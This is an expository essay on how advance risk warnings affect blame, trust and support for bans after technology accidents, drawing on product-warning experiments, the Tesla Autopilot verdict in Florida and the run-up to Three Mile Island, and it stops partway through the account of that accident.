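# Does Warning the Public in Advance Soften or Sharpen Backlash After Technology Accidents?

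## What counts as a warning and what counts as backlash

Technologies sometimes injure people in ways their makers had publicly described. Drug companies print side effects on leaflets, carmakers list the conditions in which a driving aid may fail, and AI companies publish assessments of the harm their models could do. Psychologists, lawyers and specialists in risk communication have studied how such disclosures affect the public's reaction after someone is hurt, and their findings do not all agree.

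Suppose two companies sell the same driver-assistance system. Glare off a white lorry confuses the sensors in one car from each company, and each car kills a cyclist. The first company had told its buyers and the press a year earlier that strong reflections could confuse the sensors, while the second had said nothing. Which company will people blame more, and after which crash will more of them want the system banned?

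The warning could arguably reduce or increase the first company's share of the blame. The driver of the first car knew about the glare and used the system regardless, so part of the blame moves to the driver. But the company also knew about the glare when it sold the car, and the cyclist had never read the manual.

### What makes one warning different from another

A warning is a statement, made before any harm occurs, that a technology can cause that harm. Reassurance is a statement, also made beforehand, that the risk is negligible or under control. Warnings differ in several ways that change how people later judge the warner.

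A warning may come from the developer, a regulator or an outside critic. A developer's own warning proves what the developer knew, whereas a critic's warning proves it only if the developer can be shown to have received it. Safety information also often passes through several parties before it reaches the user. Obenauer and Kalsher (2022), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, ran three studies of such chains, varying how accurate and explicit the information was. Parties were blamed less after an accident if they passed on information at least as good as what they had received, but passing on better information did not reduce their blame further. People therefore seem to judge a warner by the information it had, which is a demanding standard for a developer, who usually knows the most.

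The audience matters as well. A user can decline the product or handle it with care, but a bystander, meaning a person harmed by a technology they did not choose to use, often can do neither. Fischhoff and Merz (1994), in *The Inconvenient Public*, a chapter on product liability, list risks to third parties among the cases in which a manufacturer may have no feasible way to warn. Voters may never use the technology or live near it, but they can support a ban.

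Warnings also differ in how much they tell people. A specific warning names the failure, its likelihood or its conditions, while a general one says only that risks exist, though the difference is one of degree. In the experiments behind the UK government's *Smart Products* (2023), participants baked virtual bread for small payments while playing a memory game that hid the oven from view. The experimenters told users of the "smart" oven that a sensor would switch it off before the bread burned, but that the sensor "does not work 100% of the time". They did not mention that they had set it to work 66% of the time. The participants therefore knew what could fail, but not how closely to watch the oven.

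Specific information is most useful to people who can act on it. A driver who knows about glare can take the wheel, while a citizen who hears that a technology might one day cause a catastrophe has far fewer options. People who could have protected themselves may also end up sharing the blame. Inderst's *Sharing Guilt* examines advisers whose interests differ from their customers' and finds that they behave less well when customers can check the advice more easily. Its explanation is that guilt shifts from the adviser to the customer if the customer could have avoided the disappointment. If so, a warning can ease the warner's conscience as well as protect their reputation, and this does not always benefit the public.

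Finally, two companies can issue the same warning about glare even if only one has fitted a second sensor. The psychologist Mandel found that when a negligent person and an innocent one both contributed to a harm, participants blamed the innocent person less because of the negligent person's role, but did not blame the negligent person less because of the innocent person's role. If people treat companies the same way, a company that warned but took no precautions will have trouble passing the blame to a careful user. Lawyers debate a similar question. In *Safety Warnings*, Karnaukh (2026) asks whether a producer can shift a risk to consumers by disclosing it, or whether producers remain responsible for some risks even after disclosing them.

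### The parts of backlash

Backlash is the hostile response after harm. It has at least five components, and researchers rarely measure all of them at once:

- blame, the judgement that somebody caused the harm and should have prevented it, usually with some anger attached;
- the wish to punish, through fines, damages or prosecution;
- lost trust in the honesty or competence of those responsible;
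- refusal to use the technology;
- support for restrictions and bans.

These measures can move in opposite directions, so a warning that lowers blame may not lower the demand for a ban. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openly describing a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but more trusting of the health authorities. Whether candour appeared to work or backfire therefore depended on which outcome was measured. Participants had not yet heard of an injury, so the experiments establish this split only for the period before harm.

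*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) cites research on financial forecasts that turned out wrong. Investors lost trust in the forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, but they did not pull out of the investment.

Trust is also distinct from support for restriction, and how the two relate depends on whom people trust. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of attitudes to AI, people who trusted companies to develop the technology safely were less inclined to support regulating it, while those who trusted the government to regulate it were more inclined to. An accident that damaged trust in both could therefore push support for regulation in opposite directions, though these correlations come from a survey, not from the aftermath of an accident. Support for slowing AI down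 and support for banning certain AI technologies were closely correlated, so treating those two as one outcome is less risky.

The UK government researchers asked participants separately how much they blamed themselves, the oven, the manufacturer and the regulator for burned loaves. They also asked what participants would do with a similar real oven, from taking more care to returning it or lodging a formal complaint. People who saw more risk in the product tended to blame the product and the regulator more and themselves less. This fits poorly with the idea that warnings simply shift responsibility to the user, because a warning that makes a product seem riskier might also increase blame on the product.

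### Silence or reassurance as the baseline

Researchers have used two different comparisons to judge whether a warning softens backlash. The first is between a warning and no warning. Laughery, Laughery and colleagues (1998), in *Effects of Warnings on Responsibility Allocation*, gave 29 students eight stories about accidents with consumer products, which carried warnings in half the conditions and none in the other half. On average, the students assigned the consumer 94% of the responsibility when there was a warning and 68% when there was not.

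The second comparison is with reassurance. In November 2020 Batteux and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. One group heard a confident statement that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that there might be things nobody yet knew about it. Both groups then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Before this bad news, the groups were equally trusting and equally willing to be vaccinated, so the confident statement had given no initial advantage. Afterwards, trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell more in the group that had heard the confident statement. The differences were modest, about a third of a standard deviation.

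The experiment had no group that heard nothing about certainty, so we can't tell from it whether candour protects trust or overconfidence damages it. Suppose trust falls by three points after a confident announcement, and by two points after either a candid one or none at all. Candour would then do no better than silence, and the extra point lost after the confident announcement would come from overconfidence. A government that had never been overconfident would gain nothing by volunteering its doubts.

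A driving-simulator experiment has the same limitation. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, told some participants that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse an automated car's sensors and make it stop in an emergency "safe mode". They told the others only that a safe mode would take over if anything went wrong, which is closer to reassurance than to silence. After a malfunction, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the uninformed drivers and only from 5.75 to 5.67 among the informed ones. Trust among the uninformed drivers recovered within minutes. The warning had not significantly reduced trust before the malfunction. However, the two groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the informed drivers had also sat through a practice malfunction, which may explain the difference as much as the warning does.

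Fischhoff and Merz point out that people seldom notice what a source has left out, so an omission does the source little harm at first. But if people later learn that the omission was deliberate, the source is likely to lose all credibility. The second car company in the example above is therefore likely to lose much more credibility if its engineers had written a memo about glare than if they had never thought of it.

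### Warning before harm and admitting it afterwards

People who recommend transparency often fail to distinguish warnings from self-disclosure. A warning comes before the harm. In self-disclosure, or "stealing thunder", an organisation reports its own failure after it happens but before others reveal it, as when a retailer announces a data breach before a journalist finds the stolen records for sale. Customers can at best limit the damage by then, so the announcement gives them little responsibility for the breach. It also doesn't prove that the retailer foresaw the breach. It mainly affects whether people suspect a cover-up. Evidence that prompt admission helps a company is therefore weak evidence that an earlier warning would have helped it.

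Near misses blur the distinction because a company that reports one is both admitting a past failure and warning of a future accident. *Managing risk familiarity* (Sandman, 2013), a column by a risk communication specialist, advises telling every audience both that the backup systems worked and that the company came closer to a serious accident than it should have.

### Four ways a warning could act

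| Mechanism | What the warning changes | Predicted effect on backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility shifts to the user | A user who knew of the danger and went ahead shares the blame | Softens blame of the developer, if some user could have acted |
| The accident reveals less | People already expected such harm, so it tells them less about dangers to come | Softens alarm and support for bans |
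| The warning proves foreknowledge | The developer can no longer claim surprise | Sharpens blame and the wish to punish |
| Candour affects trust | People see the warner as honest, but may like the technology less | Softens loss of trust; may reduce use |

The second of these depends on signal value, which is how much an accident seems to reveal about future dangers, apart from the damage it did. Sandman reports that minor accidents and near misses have a larger signal effect when the risk is unfamiliar, so a warning might reduce that effect by making the risk more familiar. But he also argues that people become more outraged about a risk when they can easily picture the bad outcome, and a vivid warning could make it easier to picture.

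Foreknowledge matters because people blame others more readily for foreseeable harm, meaning harm that the person or company could have expected. Hindsight bias complicates the prediction. After an event, people tend to see it as more predictable than it was, and they will do this for the silent car company too. If everyone already thinks the silent company should have known about glare, the other company's warning adds less to the case against the company that gave it.

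### Why real accidents cannot settle the question

Comparing reactions to real accidents with and without prior warnings can't reliably show whether warnings soften or sharpen backlash, because developers and regulators warn about the things they think are dangerous. Warnings could easily be associated with worse harm and angrier publics even if no warning had ever made anyone angrier. The bias can also run the other way if the companies that warn are also the careful ones and have milder accidents.

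Results from Laughery and colleagues illustrate how large such an error can be. With no warning on either product, their students assigned the consumer 93% of the responsibility for an accident with an axe and 43% for one with fertiliser, presumably because the dangers of an axe are well known. With a warning, the figure for the axe was 98%. Comparing the warned axe with the unwarned fertiliser would therefore suggest that the warning added 55 percentage points, when it added only five for the axe.

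Famous accidents differ from one another much more than axes and fertiliser do. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, while the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The rare blood clots linked to AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine affected people who had chosen to be vaccinated. Any of these differences might explain a difference in backlash. People also interpret the same event according to their own views. Fischhoff and Merz note that Three Mile Island could strengthen the resolve of both opponents and supporters of nuclear power.

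Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Fischhoff and Merz observe that only a very small proportion of claims lead to lawsuits, that claims arise from only a small subset of injuries, and that the news media favour unusual facts and large awards. The warnings that become known are selected in a similar way. After a disaster, reporters and lawyers search the files for anyone who predicted it, and in a large organisation they will often find someone, but nobody searches for warnings about accidents that never happened.

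Experimenters avoid these problems by keeping the accident fixed and assigning the warning at random, but they lose a good deal of realism. The students in the product studies read about strangers, the simulated car stopped safely at the side of the road, and the bad news about the vaccine was a lower percentage. The historical cases are the only direct evidence about anger on the scale that follows a plane crash, and anyone who uses them has to ask what else differed between the accidents.

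## How a warning shifts responsibility to the user

A warning can soften backlash by shifting some of the blame from the developer to the user. When the car company has disclosed the problem with glare before a crash, people may reason that the company warned the driver, who could have avoided the crash by taking the wheel but relied on the system anyway.

Every step of this reasoning can fail. The driver may never have opened the manual, may have had only half a second to react, or may have been an employee with no say over which car to drive. The reasoning also applies only to the driver, not to the cyclist.

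### Assumption of risk, informed consent and failure to warn

Courts have long used versions of this argument. Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, a person who knew of a danger and freely accepted it recovers reduced damages or none. The standard example is a baseball spectator who is hit in the face by a stray ball. Informed consent is the medical counterpart. A surgeon who warns that an operation sometimes damages a nerve, and then operates competently, is generally not liable if the nerve is damaged. But the patient consented only to the risk, not to carelessness, so a surgeon who cuts the nerve through inattention is still liable. Conversely, under the doctrine of failure to warn, a manufacturer is liable if someone was harmed because it left out a warning that the person needed.

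These rules give manufacturers good reason to warn, but a warning doesn't protect them from every claim. Florida law treats a defective product and an inadequate warning as separate grounds for liability, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation filed in support of the carmaker Tesla. An injured person can therefore accept that the warning was adequate and still win by showing that the design was defective. Under one Florida test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The car company that disclosed the glare but never fitted a second sensor could lose under that test.

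### Experiments on product warnings

Laughery and colleagues wrote short stories about accidents and asked students to divide 100 points of responsibility among the manufacturer, the retailer and the consumer. In one story, a woman eight months pregnant takes ibuprofen for three days to treat a toothache, and her baby is born with severe brain damage. When the story did not mention a warning, students assigned 51% of the responsibility to the woman and 46% to the manufacturer. When it ended by describing a label that told women not to take the drug in the last three months of pregnancy, they assigned her 91% and the manufacturer 3%.

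The researchers ran four such experiments. The table gives the average shares, and nearly all of the remainder went to the retailer.

| Experiment | Students | Condition | Consumer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | No warning | 68% | 31% |
| | | Warning | 94% | 4% |
| 2 | 71 | No warning | 41% | 50% |
| | | Poor warning | 76% | 20% |
| | | Good warning | 79% | 15% |
| 3 | 38 | Poor warning | 69% | 25% |
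| | | Good warning | 83% | 11% |
| 4 | 88 | No warning | 41% | 49% |
| | | Warning | 85% | 11% |

The second experiment used products whose dangers were not obvious, such as a trampoline and a carpet cleaner, and varied the quality of the warnings. Good warnings had pictures and colour and stated the hazard, its consequences and what to do, while poor ones were vaguer and in plain text. Students who saw the poor warnings assigned almost as much responsibility to the consumer as those who saw the good ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the carpet cleaner, even a poor warning cut the manufacturer's share of responsibility from 77% to 21%.

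The quality of the warning did matter in the third experiment, where every student saw both a poor and a good warning for each product. Students assigned the manufacturer 25% of the responsibility when the warning was poor and 11% when it was good. As Laughery and colleagues acknowledge, students who saw both versions may have guessed what the researchers wanted. But the difference could also matter in practice, because someone who reads a single news report about an accident learns only that there was a warning, whereas a juror hears lawyers compare it with the one the company could have written. A perfunctory warning might therefore satisfy news readers but not a jury.

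In the fourth experiment, students also rated how obvious each hazard was. They assigned more responsibility to the consumer for more obvious hazards when there was no warning (a correlation of 0.58), but obviousness made very little difference when there was one (0.16). People seem to hold users responsible for what they knew or should have known, so a warning seems to matter most when the danger would otherwise have been hidden. This explains why a warning on an axe changed so little.

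The same experiment varied the severity of the injury. For example, a pesticide caused either a cough or the loss of half of the victim's lung capacity. Severity had no significant overall effect, as participants assigned consumers 65% of the responsibility for the milder injuries and 61% for the severe ones. When there was a warning, however, they held manufacturers somewhat more responsible for the severe version of almost every accident. Laughery and colleagues suggest that people expect a company whose product can cause severe injury to consider a safer design as well as a warning. The worst outcomes in the experiment were one person's disability or one burned house, so the results don't show that a warning would protect a company equally well after hundreds of deaths.

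The effects in these experiments are large and consistent, but there are good reasons not to apply them directly to public backlash. All 226 participants were psychology students at two universities in Houston. Those who saw a warning read it immediately after the description of the accident, where it was hard to overlook. In the second experiment, the stories without a warning ended by saying that the product contained no warning information, which may have prompted students to blame the manufacturer for the omission.

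The scoring is a bigger problem. The points had to add up to 100, so any share the consumer gained had to come from somebody else. A student who was equally angry with the manufacturer in both versions of a story, but angrier with a consumer who ignored a warning, would give the manufacturer a smaller share. A smaller share therefore doesn't prove that students were less angry with the manufacturer.

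The trampoline warnings, even the poor one, also told users not to attempt somersaults, and the man in the story broke his neck doing one. These are specific warnings in the sense used here, which greatly helps the manufacturer.

Retailers usually received less than 7% of the responsibility, with or without a warning. The exceptions were a diving board installed by a pool company (about 20%) and an antibiotic from a pharmacy (27%). Installers and pharmacists are supposed to know something about what they supply, unlike a shop assistant who sells a sealed bottle. This fits the three studies by Obenauer and Kalsher, who found that a party limited its blame by passing on information at least as good as it had received, and concluded that control over the information was important. A retailer can say that it passed on everything the manufacturer told it, but the manufacturer rarely has anyone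 further up the supply chain to blame.

### People judging their own accidents

The students were judging strangers, whereas participants in the UK government's smart-oven experiments judged failures they had taken part in, although the stakes were only about 10p per loaf. The oven participants also rated each party's blame on a separate scale, so blame could rise for everyone at once.

In one experiment, 71 people used a smart oven and 70 used a conventional one. Everyone with a smart oven had read that its sensor did not always work. They still blamed themselves less than the conventional-oven users did, and they blamed the oven, the manufacturer and the regulator more. Blame on the manufacturer increased the most. Since nobody used a smart oven without this general warning, the experiment can't isolate the warning's effect, but the warning was not enough to cancel the extra blame that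 came with the automation.

A second experiment, with 185 people, varied how much information the oven displayed while it was baking. One version showed only that the anti-burn sensor was active, and the other also showed whether the current risk of burning was low, medium or high. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed any of the four parties. People with the fuller display did think the oven was riskier, and the researchers used the link between perceived risk and blame to estimate that disclosure indirectly increased blame on the manufacturer. This estimate is weaker evidence than the direct comparison because the researchers did not randomly assign people's perceptions of risk. The extra information was also hard to use because the memory game hid the oven.

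A third experiment showed the clearest shift. In it, 200 people saw a label promising that the sensor would protect their loaves either "up to 75%" or "up to 99%" of the time. The true figure was 66% for both groups. People who saw the more modest promise blamed themselves more and the manufacturer less, and were less inclined to return the oven or complain to the regulator. Even the modest label overstated the protection, so this is evidence that strong reassurance increases blame on the manufacturer, not that warnings remove it.

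For automated products, though, saying nothing may have much the same effect as reassurance. In a later experiment, people who received no promise judged the oven's performance much as people promised 99% did. The researchers concluded that users expect a great deal of a smart oven unless told otherwise. If that holds for other automated products, a company that stays silent may be blamed as if it had promised high performance. But the experiment found no significant difference in blame between people promised 99% and people promised nothing, so this remains a guess.

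### Drivers who supervise an automated car

A warning shifts responsibility to the user less easily with driver-assistance systems. The driver must watch the road and take over when the system fails, so in principle the driver could always have prevented the crash. But the system does much of the driving and gives the driver reasons to stop paying attention.

Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes caused by either a car's automation or its driver. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, a Society for Risk Analysis press release on the study, reports that participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer for an automated crash more than they blamed the driver for a crash the driver caused. They also found the automated crash less acceptable and thought the victim deserved more compensation, whether the victim was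 injured or killed. Liu attributes this to the stronger negative feelings that automated crashes provoke. The study did not test warnings, but it suggests that a carmaker's warning has more blame to shift than a label on a stepladder.

A real jury in Florida faced the question in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, drove through a junction and hit a parked SUV, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was killed, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

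The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the many warnings McGee had received. Whenever a driver switched on the automatic steering, the car displayed a message to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual, which drivers could open on the touchscreen, restricted the feature to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". In three months, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. He later testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to react to stop signs, and he agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from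 at least 1,000 feet away.

The case for shifting responsibility to the user was very strong, and the jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault, as Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes in a brief supporting Tesla. Tesla's 33% was far more than the 4% to 15% that Laughery's students gave manufacturers whose products carried good or ordinary warnings, and about what they gave manufacturers with no warning in the first experiment. One jury that has sat through a trial is not really comparable with students reading a paragraph, but the warnings clearly protected Tesla less than the experiments would suggest.

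The warnings protected Tesla even less from punitive damages. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. (The figure of $329 million in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* appears to include the driver's share of the compensation.) The jurors thought the driver was mostly at fault, yet they ordered Tesla to pay almost five times as much in punitive damages as in compensation. Measuring the backlash only by the division of fault would therefore miss most of it.

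The court's order contains some likely reasons why Tesla's many warnings did little to sway the jurors, though the verdict itself gives none. Tesla had offered reassurance alongside its warnings. One of its commercials claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. There is no evidence that McGee saw or heard either statement, but he testified that he had probably watched videos about the car, including one of people driving it without their hands. He understood that he was responsible for driving, but he also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and being told to pay attention had not corrected this belief.

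Tesla could also have done more than warn. The manual restricted automatic steering to certain roads, but the car let McGee use it elsewhere. Tesla had recorded his misuse but had not significantly restricted his access. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for obstacles outside its lane.

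The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that braking for objects outside the lane can cause dangerous false stops, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that manufacturers have no duty to warn of obvious risks, and that everyone knows distracted driving kills. Looking away from the road is obviously dangerous, but it is much less obvious that a car able to steer itself and detect a parked SUV may still drive into it. According to the court's order, the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not alert McGee to any of them.

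In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Washington Legal Foundation argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages in such cases if the manufacturer complied with industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, or was less at fault than somebody else. If the appeals court accepts the last argument, a warning that shifts most of the fault to the user would also protect the manufacturer from punitive damages, which it did not do at trial. Electrek, a news site, reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems died in committee in March.

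### Bystanders

Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought a Tesla, read its manual or agreed to anything. McGee could accept risks for himself but not for them, so Tesla could hardly argue that they had assumed the risk.

A warning can shift responsibility to the user even when the victim never received it. The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee although the victims were bystanders. In the ibuprofen story, the victim was a newborn baby, and the label still shifted nearly all of the manufacturer's share of responsibility to the mother. The division of fault seems to depend on whether someone who was warned, not necessarily the victim, could have prevented the harm. When a chemical plant leaks, there is usually no such person between the plant and the people asleep next door, so the owner has no careless customer to blame, even after warning the whole town.

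Being a bystander could still affect other parts of backlash, such as support for restrictions. A Tesla owner who reads about McGee can decide to leave a dropped phone on the floor, but a pedestrian has no similar precaution to take and may reasonably conclude that the only protection is a rule about what cars are allowed to do. This remains untested because none of the product experiments measured support for restrictions.

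### Users who could not have acted on the warning

A worker who must operate a dangerous machine or lose their job does not meaningfully accept the risk by reading a warning. Earlier surveys that Laughery and colleagues summarise suggest that people take such constraints into account. For products used at work, respondents assigned 26% of the responsibility for safety to employees and 22% to their employers. For products that children use, they assigned the child more responsibility with each year of age from 2 to 18, and the parents correspondingly less. The surveys named products without describing any accident, but respondents evidently cared about who could do something about safety. Patients who need a treatment and have no safer substitute are in a similar position to the worker. Vaccines are a more complicated case because declining one is also risky.

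A warning can shift responsibility to users even if they may not have read it. Nothing in the two sample stories that Laughery and colleagues print with their poor warnings indicates whether the victim had read the label, but students still shifted responsibility to the victims. Presumably they thought that people should read the label on a trampoline before using it. It would be rash to assume the same of a clause deep in an online agreement that the company knows almost nobody opens. In the Tesla case, the two sides disputed whether McGee had ever read the manual, but the messages on his dashboard made the answer less important.

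A warning shifts the least responsibility to users when it gives them nothing to do. Suppose the ibuprofen label had said only that the drug could cause serious harm. The woman with the toothache would have had no reason to think that her pregnancy mattered, and she could have avoided the harm only by giving up painkillers altogether. People could hardly say that she should have known better, but they could ask why the manufacturer had not told her what it knew about the last three months of pregnancy.

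## How a warning changes what an accident reveals: nuclear power

A warning can change how people react to an accident even if they can't act on it, because it changes what they expect. People who live near a nuclear plant can't take over the controls as a driver can. But they learn little from a minor accident if they have heard that one is likely every few decades. If they have heard that an accident is practically impossible, the same accident gives them reason to think that the people in charge may be wrong about other things too.

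### Signal value and social amplification

The psychologist Paul Slovic explained signal value in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, and two qualities explained much of the pattern in the ratings: how much people dreaded a hazard, and how new or poorly understood they thought it was. Nuclear power scored high on both. People tend to treat even a small accident involving such a hazard as a sign of worse to come.

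In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues compare a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The wreck may kill many people but cause little public disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. The reactor accident may kill nobody and still cause great concern if people conclude that nobody fully understands or controls the risk.

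The paper calls the wider process social amplification. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends select and interpret information about a hazard before they pass it on. The public's response then has effects of its own, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new regulations. The process can also make people worry too little, as in the paper's examples of indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

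These effects often spread well beyond the company that had the accident. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. A company that warns about its product can also be hurt by accidents at companies that gave no warning. If the silent carmaker's system kills a cyclist, people may lose confidence in driver-assistance systems generally, including the one whose maker warned about the glare.

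Kasperson and colleagues also list a kind of reassurance among the events that could have high signal value. If regulators announce that a contaminant in the water supply poses only a very low risk compared with other risks, people might conclude that the regulators do not care about those who will be harmed. They offer this as an illustration and report no measurements of it. They call their whole account a "fledgling" framework, which explains many reactions after the fact but does not predict how large any of them will be.

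Whether a warning makes a hazard familiar enough to lower an accident's signal value probably depends on what the warning contains. If an operator explains which valves tend to stick and what the staff do when one sticks, people have a reason to see a stuck valve as an ordinary fault. Warning only that something might go badly wrong confirms that the technology is dangerous without helping people understand it.

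### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much expectations could matter. Suppose a nuclear operator is either careless or careful, and the public thinks there is a 10% chance that it is careless. A careless operator has one accident every 20 years on average. The operator has announced how often a careful operator would have an accident, and the public believes the figure. The plant then has an accident within 10 years.

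If accidents happen at random at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in 10 years is 1 − e^(−10/T), where T is the average number of years between accidents. This gives:

- 39.3% for a careless operator (T = 20);
- 1.0% for a careful operator, if the announced figure was one accident in 1,000 years;
- 9.5% for a careful operator, if the announced figure was one accident in 100 years.

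Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an operator who has had an accident is careless. It divides the chance of a careless operator having an accident by the total chance of an accident:

- after the claim of one in 1,000 years: (0.10 × 0.393) ÷ (0.10 × 0.393 + 0.90 × 0.010) ≈ 81%;
- after the claim of one in 100 years: (0.10 × 0.393) ÷ (0.10 × 0.393 + 0.90 × 0.095) ≈ 31%.

After the same accident, people who had heard the reassuring figure become fairly sure that the operator is careless, because a careful one would almost never have had an accident so soon. People who had heard the more worrying figure still think bad luck is more likely than carelessness.

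However, the warned public also thought the plant was more dangerous from the start. The same numbers give the chance people would assign to an accident in the next 10 years, before and after the first accident.

| | Operator claimed one accident in 1,000 years | Operator claimed one accident in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the operator is careless, before the accident | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the operator is careless, after the accident | 81% | 31% |
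| Expected chance of an accident in the next 10 years, before | 5% | 12% |
| Expected chance of an accident in the next 10 years, after | 32% | 19% |

Whether the warning prevents a ban depends on how much risk voters will accept. If they accept up to a 25% chance of an accident per decade, they let both operators open and, after an accident, close only the one that gave the reassuring figure. If they accept 15%, they let both open but close both after an accident. If they accept only 10%, the operator who warned them never gets to open, while the other runs until its accident. A developer who fears rejection therefore has a motive to reassure voters, even if an accident would later hurt it much more.

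The calculation leaves out several factors that could matter. It assumes that the warning doesn't affect the initial 10%, although people might take candour as evidence of care, or take the worrying figure as evidence that the whole industry is careless. It also treats all accidents as alike, but a meltdown could surprise people who had been warned only about minor leaks as much as anyone else. Finally, the warning in the example gives a number, whereas a general statement that "no technology is free of risk" would let people keep assuming one accident in 1,000 years and react much as if they had heard the reassurance.

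### How information changes as people pass it on

Most people would hear the operator's figure from a newspaper or a friend, and either might leave out the reassuring parts.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested how information changes as it passes from person to person, using 154 people arranged in chains. The first person in each chain read four articles that together gave a balanced account of either nuclear energy or food additives, then wrote a message for the next person. That person read only the message and wrote a new one, and so on through eight positions. The share of negative statements rose along the nuclear chains but did not rise significantly along the food-additive chains. Overall, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about additives.

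The researchers also tried to correct the drift. At the sixth position each chain split in two, and in one branch the sixth person received the original articles as well as the latest message. This led to fewer distorted statements, but it did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements in the nuclear chains.

The contrast with food additives is weak, because there were only seven chains for each topic and a direct test did not show that the two topics drifted at different rates. The participants were also mostly in their early twenties and had no accident to discuss. Still, the experiment suggests that a balanced warning may reach much of the public as a mostly negative one. Participants who said they knew more about their topic passed on messages that were less negative, and changed their own views less in response to negative ones. If knowledge was the cause, explaining a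 technology long before an accident might limit alarm more than issuing balanced statements afterward.

### What Americans had heard before Three Mile Island

The most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant happened in 1979, after the public had heard both strong reassurance and loud warnings for several years.

Much of the reassurance rested on the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, that meant about one meltdown every 200 years. The executive summary compared the danger to the public from reactor accidents with the danger from meteorites.

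The study's technical volumes were less comforting, showing that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. In 1978 a review panel concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. In January 1979, two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, but few members of the public are likely to have noticed.

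The pattern was similar near the plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, had consistently said the plant was safe. The company had also described problems at the second reactor in weekly press releases, but local journalists did not follow these up and often did not understand them.

The press releases were specific warnings of a sort, but most people understood the company to be saying that the plant was safe. A warning can't lower an accident's signal value if nobody has taken it in, so a developer that discloses its problems in documents nobody reads should expect the public to react as if it had published only the reassurance.

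Critics had been much more prominent. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had been attacking the industry's claims about emergency cooling since the early 1970s, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had brought together opponents of nuclear power at national conferences. In 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division and said publicly that reactors were not safe enough.

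*The China Syndrome* opened in cinemas on 16 March 1979. In the film, a faulty gauge misleads operators about the water level in a reactor, and they nearly uncover the core. An expert says a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. People in the nuclear industry dismissed the film as unrealistic. The accident at Three Mile Island, which is in Pennsylvania, began 12 days after the film opened.

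There had also been a more precise warning, which the public had not heard. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time the same thing happened at Three Mile Island.

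### The accident and the official statements

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

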